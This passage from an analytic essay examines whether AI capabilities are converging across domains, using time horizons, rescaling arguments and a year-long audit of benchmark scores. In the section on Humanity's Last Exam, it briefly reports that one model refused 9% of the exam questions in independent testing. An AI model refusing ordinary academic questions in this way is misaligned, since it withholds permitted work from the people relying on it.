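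Ratios are also less sensitive to errors in the human times. If everyone who attempted the tasks in one domain took twice as long as they should have, every horizon in that domain would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which might affect the growth rate too, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

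However, equal ratios between time horizons can be unequal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted held-out results better than the standard one on all twelve measures they used.

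If computer-use tasks had a similar flat stretch, a small improvement could raise the computer-use horizon from 2 minutes to 30. The ratio of the software horizon to the computer-use horizon would then fall sharply, even if software ability improved more. The curve comes only from software tasks, so other domains may have flat stretches elsewhere or none.

### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but a test can only measure it up to about the length of its longest tasks. Lewis notes that each doubling of the horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score. At that rate, going from 0% to 100% takes about 17 doublings. The original tasks took people from one second to 16 hours, a range of about 16 doublings. The horizon therefore stops being measurable at about the point where the percentage score reaches its ceiling.

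Horizons read from the curve beyond that point are guesses. In the example with ten-minute tasks, raising the score from 95% to 98% lengthens the horizon from 5 hours to 15, although the model has never attempted anything longer than ten minutes. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and its horizon can't rise above 5 hours. METR found that near the ceiling on GPQA Diamond, the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so it could not estimate their horizons reliably.

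In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks longer than eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. The new tasks made the results for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

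The new task suite also changed the trend. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, although chance and new testing software also played a part. An open-ended scale doesn't remove the replacement effect described in step three. If METR had enlarged its software suite while the computer-use tests stayed the same, the ratio between the two domains would have changed.

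The enlarged suite lasted only a few months. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called it nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That same month, METR warned in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. By May, METR was warning on its main page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

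Near the ceiling, a model's measured horizon can fall when its results improve. Lewis edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, and its horizon fell by about 25%. The failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

The same problem affected a different suite, which measures time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour because the model was close to solving the whole suite.

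Adding longer tasks is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR released an update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the originals. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

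Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. A horizon beyond a suite's reliable range is best reported as a lower limit, such as "at least 16 hours". If the software horizon is beyond that range and the computer-use horizon isn't, the ratio of the first to the second is also a lower limit, so the analyst can't tell whether it is shrinking.

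### Other pairs of scales

Fogelson and colleagues show that many scales with a maximum have a close relative without one.

| Scale with a maximum | Scale without a maximum | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Number of nines | 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three |
| Win rate | Playing strength | Win rate = own strength/(own strength + opponent's strength) |
| Success rate per step | Number of steps a model can complete | Steps ≈ −ln(q)/(error rate per step), for an overall success rate of q |

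The same error rates can show a gap between two domains shrinking, holding steady or growing, depending on the scale. Suppose the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% in a strong domain and from 2% to 0.2% in a weak one. The gap in success rates per step shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1. Measured in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, the gap stays at 0.3. But the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time rises from 69 to 693 in the strong domain and from 34 to 346 in the weak one, so the gap on that scale grows about tenfold.

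The purpose of the comparison can determine which scale to use. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who work with coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so a success rate with a maximum of 100% suits this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep benefiting as agents become able to complete longer ones. Both could be right if the first said that two domains had become equally useful and the second said that the gap between them had grown.

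Playing strength is another scale with no maximum that still needs contests that separate the players. A player with a strength of 9 wins 90% of games against an opponent with a strength of 1, and a player with a strength of 99 wins 99%. Lewis notes that the best chess engines almost always draw with each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers begin games from unbalanced positions to find out which engine is better. This change is another form of turnover, and the new contest may not measure the same skill.

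### Order without distance

Lewis has a more basic objection, which applies to every scale discussed so far. Applied to spread, it runs as follows:

1. To say that spread in ability has grown or shrunk, an analyst has to compare distances between abilities at two dates.
2. This requires a scale on which one unit is the same amount of ability everywhere.
3. Test results show only which of two performances is better, so any rescaling that preserves the order fits them equally well.
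4. Therefore, test results alone can't show that spread in ability has grown or shrunk.

Temperature meets the second condition. Thermodynamics explains why going from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as going from 70°C to 80°C, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at the subject than one who gets 4, but the marks don't show how much better.

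The third premise is open to challenge, because item response theory does give equal units if every question in a test has the same slope. One more unit of ability then raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every question. Lewis accepts this but replies that the unit measures success at answering questions, which may not be proportional to the ability behind it. For example, a model that beats another on 99.9% of coding problems has odds of about 1,000 to 1 of beating it on any given problem, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding.

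The objection also applies to time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability on a log-odds scale, without converting it to minutes. After they adjusted the scale's zero and unit, their estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. A chart of time-horizon doublings is therefore close to a chart of log-odds labeled in more familiar units.

The choice of scale can change whether a gap appears to grow. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled the reading scores of American children in their first years of school without changing the order of any two results. On some scales the gap between Black and white pupils grew as the children got older, while on others it stayed roughly flat.

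Suppose everyone in one group scores 2 in the first year and 6 in the second, while everyone in another group scores 4 and then 8. The gap between the groups is 2 in both years. Squaring the scores makes the gap grow from 12 to 28, while taking their square roots makes it shrink from 0.59 to 0.38. Both transformations keep the four scores in the same order.

Comparing domains is harder still. Pupils in Bond and Lang's study took the same tests, so any rescaling applied to both groups. A mathematics benchmark and a visual one have separate scales, so an analyst could rescale one without the other. Without a common standard, such as human working time or human performance, the analyst can't even say which domain is ahead.

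The objection is convincing against claims about ability as such, but weaker against claims about quantities that people care about directly. Suppose a model can do 100 minutes' worth of tasks in one domain and 2 minutes' worth in another, and a year later it can do 800 and 16. The difference in how much work a person can hand over has grown, and saying so requires no theory of intelligence. The claim becomes doubtful only when someone concludes from it that the model's abilities have moved apart.

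### What survives any rescaling

Some conclusions depend only on order, so they hold on every scale. The most useful is whether a model does better than a particular group of people in each domain, as with the human groups in step five. The best model in Stanford HAI's report read analog clocks far worse than people did, and no rescaling of the test can put the model ahead.

This kind of comparison also works where time horizons don't. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results identify work at which models had not caught up with people, though neither gives a horizon in minutes.

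An analyst can record the date a model first passed each group in each domain. Rescaling is only one possible source of error, so these dates still depend on sound answer keys and fairly chosen questions.

A record of which human groups a model has passed shows very little about the spread of its abilities, because this scale also has a maximum. Suppose a model is above experts in mathematics and below the average person at reading clocks, and a year later it has passed the average person at clocks too. Its abilities may look more even, although its mathematics may have improved far more than its clock reading that year. The record can't show that improvement because there is no higher human group left to pass in mathematics.

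The gaps between groups also vary by domain. Most adults read clocks about equally well, whereas years of training separate an average adult from a professional mathematician. A model that overtakes one group in each domain may therefore have improved more in one domain than in the other.

Rescaling also doesn't change delays in calendar time, as long as the two domains share a standard and are rescaled in the same way. In the table of horizons, computer use reaches every level about 23 months after software, close to the two-year delay METR found. Squaring the horizons or taking their logarithms wouldn't change when each domain reaches a given level.

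The ratio between two domains' horizons can grow even when the delay between them stays constant. If horizons double every seven months, a domain that is two years behind another has a horizon about 1/11 as long. If they double every four months, the same delay means a horizon 1/64 as long. An analyst who reports only the delay would miss this almost sixfold increase in the ratio.

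## Step seven: audit a full year of scores

A real year of results shows how much the earlier steps matter. The table gives the best published scores in six domains in autumn 2025 and autumn 2026.

| Domain | Test | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | FrontierMath | 25% | 94% | 69 | 3.9 |
| Expert academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 38.3% | 74.2% | 36 | 1.5 |
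| Visual puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | 45.1% | 95.8% | 51 | 3.3 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 89.9% | 67 | 3.4 |
| Computer use | OSWorld | 66.3% | 85.4% (June) | 19 | 1.1 |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 39 | 3.3 |

The standard deviation across the six tests fell from 19.9 points to 18.7, and in log-odds it fell from 1.35 to 1.15. Taken at face value, these declines suggest that AI capabilities became slightly more even.

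The Remote Labor Index is the only one of these tests that the earlier steps haven't used. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The 41.3% on this index and the 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

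For 2025, Epoch AI reports GPT-5's score on FrontierMath, and Stanford HAI reports the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and OSWorld. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives the 94% on FrontierMath. The coding scores and the later ARC-AGI-2 score come from step three.

### Are these the same tests?

The FrontierMath scores at the two dates probably come from different versions of the test. Todd's 94% almost certainly refers to the corrected version, because a model could hardly have scored that high on the old one, in which about a third of the problems were broken. If GPT-5 got no credit for the broken problems in 2025, its 25% corresponds to about 37% of the sound ones. Using 37% instead only reduces the 2025 spread from 19.9 points to 19.5.

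The Humanity's Last Exam scores may not be comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and Stanford HAI does not say whether its 38.3% was achieved with them. Tools can make a large difference. In the developers' figures that R&D World collected in June, GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without and 64.5% with. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools, according to Anthropic's results as reproduced by Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools. If the 2025 score was also without tools, 60.9% is a better comparison than 74.2%.

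Refusals can also lower a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 got 53% on the exam in independent testing and refused 9% of the questions. If the testers counted those refusals as wrong answers, it got 58% of the remaining questions right.

The 89.9% score on SWE-bench Pro is a developer's own figure. Scale AI's standardised set-up, which produced a score of 61.5%, is probably closer to the conditions behind the 23.3% at launch.

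The 2026 OSWorld score is from June, the latest date for which R&D World gives one. The best score so far can't go down, so the autumn figure is at least 85.4%. The developers' figures are for a version called OSWorld-Verified, while Stanford HAI refers only to OSWorld, so the tasks may differ slightly.

A model can score lower when it reasons more. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, a coding test, at its second-highest effort setting and 45.7% at the highest, which cost three times as much. An analyst who always picks the highest setting therefore won't always get the best score.

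### Computing the spread again

If we use 60.9% for Humanity's Last Exam and 61.5% for SWE-bench Pro, the spread in percentage points rises from 19.9 to 20.0 instead of falling. The spread in log-odds still falls, from 1.35 to 1.28.

The next correction removes tests that were near a ceiling or a floor. It's best to use a cut-off that someone else has published, so the analyst can't choose one to suit the result. For its domain indices, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. None of the domains here has two tests, but the same range can serve as a filter. It removes the Remote Labor Index, where the score was 2.5% in 2025, and ARC-AGI-2, where the score was 95.8% in 2026.

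The last change replaces OSWorld with its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, on which the best model completed 44.3% of the tasks. The table shows the spread in autumn 2025 and autumn 2026 for each version of the portfolio, including one that uses SWE-bench Verified for coding (77.2% in September 2025 and 95.5% by June 2026).

| Version | Spread in points | Spread in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All six tests | 19.9 → 18.7 | 1.35 → 1.15 |
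| Better-matched settings for two tests | 19.9 → 20.0 | 1.35 → 1.28 |
| SWE-bench Verified for coding | 24.8 → 19.3 | 1.57 → 1.25 |
| Four tests between 5% and 95% | 17.2 → 7.4 | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| All six, with OSWorld 2.0 in 2026 | 19.9 → 22.6 | 1.35 → 1.37 |
| The four tests, with OSWorld 2.0 in 2026 | 17.2 → 19.5 | 0.74 → 1.14 |

Removing the extreme tests makes the convergence look much stronger. Most of the fall in the spread in percentage points is what we would expect from step two, because all four remaining scores were above 70% in 2026 and had little room to differ. The spread fell much less in log-odds, which supports this reading.

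Replacing OSWorld makes the spread across all six tests rise by 2.7 points instead of falling by 1.2. In log-odds, that spread is almost flat. Across the four remaining tests, the spread rises on both scales.

### One release in November

An analyst can find out which tests matter most by leaving out each of the original six in turn. The spread still falls on both scales if any one of FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 or SWE-bench Pro is left out. Leaving out either of the other two changes that result.

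The scores appear to converge in points only because OSWorld had by far the highest score in 2025 and the others then caught up with it. Without OSWorld, the spread rises from about 15 points to 20.

Without the Remote Labor Index, the spread between the two dates roughly halves in points, from 15.6 to 7.7, but rises slightly in log-odds, from 0.68 to 0.73. The index had the lowest score at both dates. In 2026, it alone accounts for 72% of the sum of squared distances from the average used to calculate the standard deviation.

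The index's 2026 score depends on a single model. Anthropic's results give about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. If the score were 21% instead of 41.3% and the other scores were unchanged, the spread would rise from 19.9 to 25.9 points, and from 1.35 to 1.47 in log-odds. The audit would therefore have shown divergence on both scales just before Fable 5.2's release and convergence on both just after.

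The improvement may still be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the gain on the index as large and important, while some other tests barely moved compared with Opus 5.5. But a year's trend in spread shouldn't depend on whether the year ends on a Sunday or a Monday. Plotting the spread after every major release would be safer than comparing two dates.

The spread at the other end of the year is also fragile, because 2.5% is so close to the floor. If the best agent had scored 1.5% in 2025, the spread in log-odds would have been 1.52 instead of 1.35, and at 3.5% it would have been 1.23. One percentage point on one test can change the spread by almost as much as the whole measured trend of 0.19. The same change hardly affects the spread when it is measured in percentage points.

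The Remote Labor Index also uses a different kind of score from FrontierMath, where 100% means that every answer is correct. The index measures how often an agent does at least as well as one professional. A second professional of equal skill would presumably match or beat the first only a little more than half the time. If so, 41.3% is much closer to human level than it looks next to a 94% in mathematics, and part of the spread in 2026 comes from mixing two kinds of score.

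### A harder test of computer use

OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 differ mainly in how long their tasks are. Computer science students took a median of about two minutes on the original tasks, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI gives a median of roughly 1.6 hours for the new ones, nearly 50 times as long. A model could easily be good at short tasks and unreliable at long ones, so the scores of 85.4% and 44.3% may both be accurate.

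Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks with an average of 27 checkpoints each. Claude Opus 5 passed every checkpoint in 44.3% of the tasks, but the same work scored 77.7% with partial credit. The choice of score determines whether the spread across all six tests rises or falls. The spread was 19.9 points in 2025, and in 2026 it is 22.6 with the strict score or 18.6 with partial credit.

The strict score is also noisy. With 108 tasks, its standard error is almost 5 points. Opus 5 scored 33.0% at medium effort, 36.9% at high, 33.3% at extra high and 44.3% at maximum. Some of that variation is probably due to chance.

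Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of such results, notes that Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading (41.7% strict, 77.9% partial). OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that didn't need the internet and reported only partial credit (72.6%).

The fairest comparison would use OSWorld 2.0 at both dates, but Claude Opus 4.5, which set the 2025 score on the original OSWorld, came out before the new test. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Opus 4.5 would presumably have done no better, so its score on the new test would be between 0% and 20.6%.

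For any score in that range, the 2025 spread across the six tests is between about 13 and 17 points, well below the 22.6 of 2026. Using the new test in both years therefore shows a clear divergence in points, while using the old test in both years shows a small convergence. In log-odds, the spread with the new test grows if Opus 4.5 would have completed more than about 3% of the tasks and shrinks if it would have completed fewer.

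### The missing clock score

ClockBench would be a natural seventh test, because reading clocks is the best-known example of a simple task that AI gets wrong. The best 2025 model on ClockBench's leaderboard scored 39.4%. The Decoder reported 13.3% in September 2025, but that figure came from the first eleven models tested, so it isn't the right starting point for the best score of that autumn.

The latest score Stanford HAI gives is from March 2026, when GPT-5.4 reached 50.6%. The models in the table above have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic lists better vision among Fable 5.2's strengths, so the best score in autumn 2026 could be anywhere from 50.6% to nearly 100%.

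An analyst can still work out how much the missing score matters. With ClockBench added to the original six tests, the 2025 spread is 18.5 points. If clock reading was still at 50.6% in autumn 2026, the spread rose to 20.2. If it had reached 90%, the spread fell to 17.7. The spread would be unchanged at a clock-reading score of about 61%, so whether the seven scores converged depends on the unpublished result. In log-odds, the spread falls in both cases, but only from 1.26 to 1.23 if clock reading hadn't improved since March.

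This is a useful way to handle any gap in the data. Leaving ClockBench out would treat the gap as if it didn't matter, and carrying the March score forward would assume nothing had changed.

### Gold medals and clocks

Journalists and policymakers widely quote the AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual review of AI. Its 2026 edition illustrates jaggedness in one sentence, which contrasts AI's olympiad gold medal with its misreading of clocks.

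This describes March 2026 well. The score for clocks, about 50%, is near the middle of the scale, so neither a ceiling nor a floor produced it, and models would still score below people however the scores were rescaled. Models also made larger mistakes. When they misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

There is also some evidence that lack of practice doesn't fully explain the weakness. Stanford HAI describes a study in which researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at reading familiar styles of clock, but not photographs of real clocks or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

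The sentence combines two models, since Google's Gemini Deep Think won the medal and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best score on clocks. The contrast was sharper within a single company's models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read 32.2% of the clocks correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the Arena leaderboard that month, scored 8.9%, the lowest of the fifteen models in Stanford HAI's chart.

However, the olympiad example doesn't show whether capabilities are becoming more or less even. With a different mathematics test, clock reading can look like the stronger domain. In autumn 2025, the best models scored 39.4% on clocks and 25% on FrontierMath. The olympiad example is convincing because the model is compared with people, and it did as well as the best students at the olympiad but worse than ordinary adults at reading clocks.

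*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) gives a longer list of tasks at which AI lags behind. It includes telling the time, planning in several steps and "certain expert-level academic exams". The exams probably don't belong with the other tasks. Almost no human could do well on Humanity's Last Exam, and its scores started low partly because its makers kept questions that models had failed. The best score roughly doubled within a year.

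Another of the Index's contrasts is weaker than it looks because both figures come from simulators. It reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of manipulation tasks in simulation but at only 12% of "real household tasks". The 12% comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which the same report describes as a simulation benchmark. The gap is therefore between short tasks and long ones, not between the laboratory and the home. With partial credit, the winning team's score rises from 12% to 26%.

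### Scores as a percentage of human performance

The Index also charts the best model's score on eleven benchmarks each year as a percentage of the human score. The lines climb towards 100% or pass it, and Stanford HAI notes that some of the largest recent gains were on tasks where models had scored far below humans a few years earlier. A reader could easily conclude that AI's weaknesses are disappearing.

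Dividing by the human score makes the domains easier to compare, but it gives each test a different ceiling. Computer science students completed 72.35% of the OSWorld tasks, so a perfect model would reach 138% on the chart. On GPQA Diamond, where the experts scored 81.2%, the maximum is 123%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, it's 113%. Once models saturate all three tests, the chart will show them as strongest at computer use, only because the human score was lowest on OSWorld.

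This scale can also confuse readers about how close models are to a test's maximum score. The Index says that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose "to close to 100%" in 2025, but later puts the top models in the low-to-mid 70s. Both can be true if the first figure is a percentage of a human baseline somewhere under 80%. Anyone who copied that figure into a table of raw scores would wrongly conclude that the test had reached its ceiling.

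The Index's figures for faulty questions could be misread in a similar way. The Index calls them error rates, credits them to Truong and colleagues, and gives a range from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. The share among all questions would be much lower. If 42% of the answers in GSM8K's key were wrong, the test's effective ceiling would be about 58%, yet GPT-5 scores more than 95%.

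### Sorting the findings

Some findings hold on every version of the audit:

- The best score rose in every domain, including after the corrections for tools, set-up and faulty problems.
- Models overtook the human comparison group on two tests. In autumn 2025 they were below the students on OSWorld and below the average person on ARC-AGI-2, and a year later they were above both. For computer use, this applies only to short tasks.
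- In March 2026, the best models were far worse than ordinary people at reading clocks, and a model had already matched the best school students at olympiad mathematics.

Others depend on the portfolio or the scale:

- The direction of the trend in spread changes with the test of computer use, with the choice between strict and partial grading, and with the date on which the year ends.
- The size of any convergence varies as well. In points, the fall ranges from 1.2 with the original six tests to almost 10 with the four that pass the filter.
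- Freelance work gained 39 points, little more than half as much as mathematics. In log-odds, its gain of 3.3 is not far behind the 3.9 for mathematics, and the same as for visual puzzles.
- Computer use is either one of AI's stronger domains or one of its weakest, depending on whether the tasks take two minutes or an hour and a half.

The data cannot settle a third group of questions:

- Nobody can tell from these scores whether models still read clocks badly in autumn 2026.
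- Mathematical ability may have risen far beyond what a score of 94% can show. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, an open problem from 1991, and no FrontierMath score could reflect that.
- Whether the underlying abilities drew closer together is unknown, because a unit of log-odds on a coding test needn't represent the same improvement as a unit on a visual test.

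A few test runs would shrink the last two groups considerably. Running Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 on ClockBench would fill the largest gap. Running Opus 4.5 on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5 on the corrected FrontierMath would give two more domains the same test at both dates. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are 2025 models, so these two runs are possible only while their developers still offer them.
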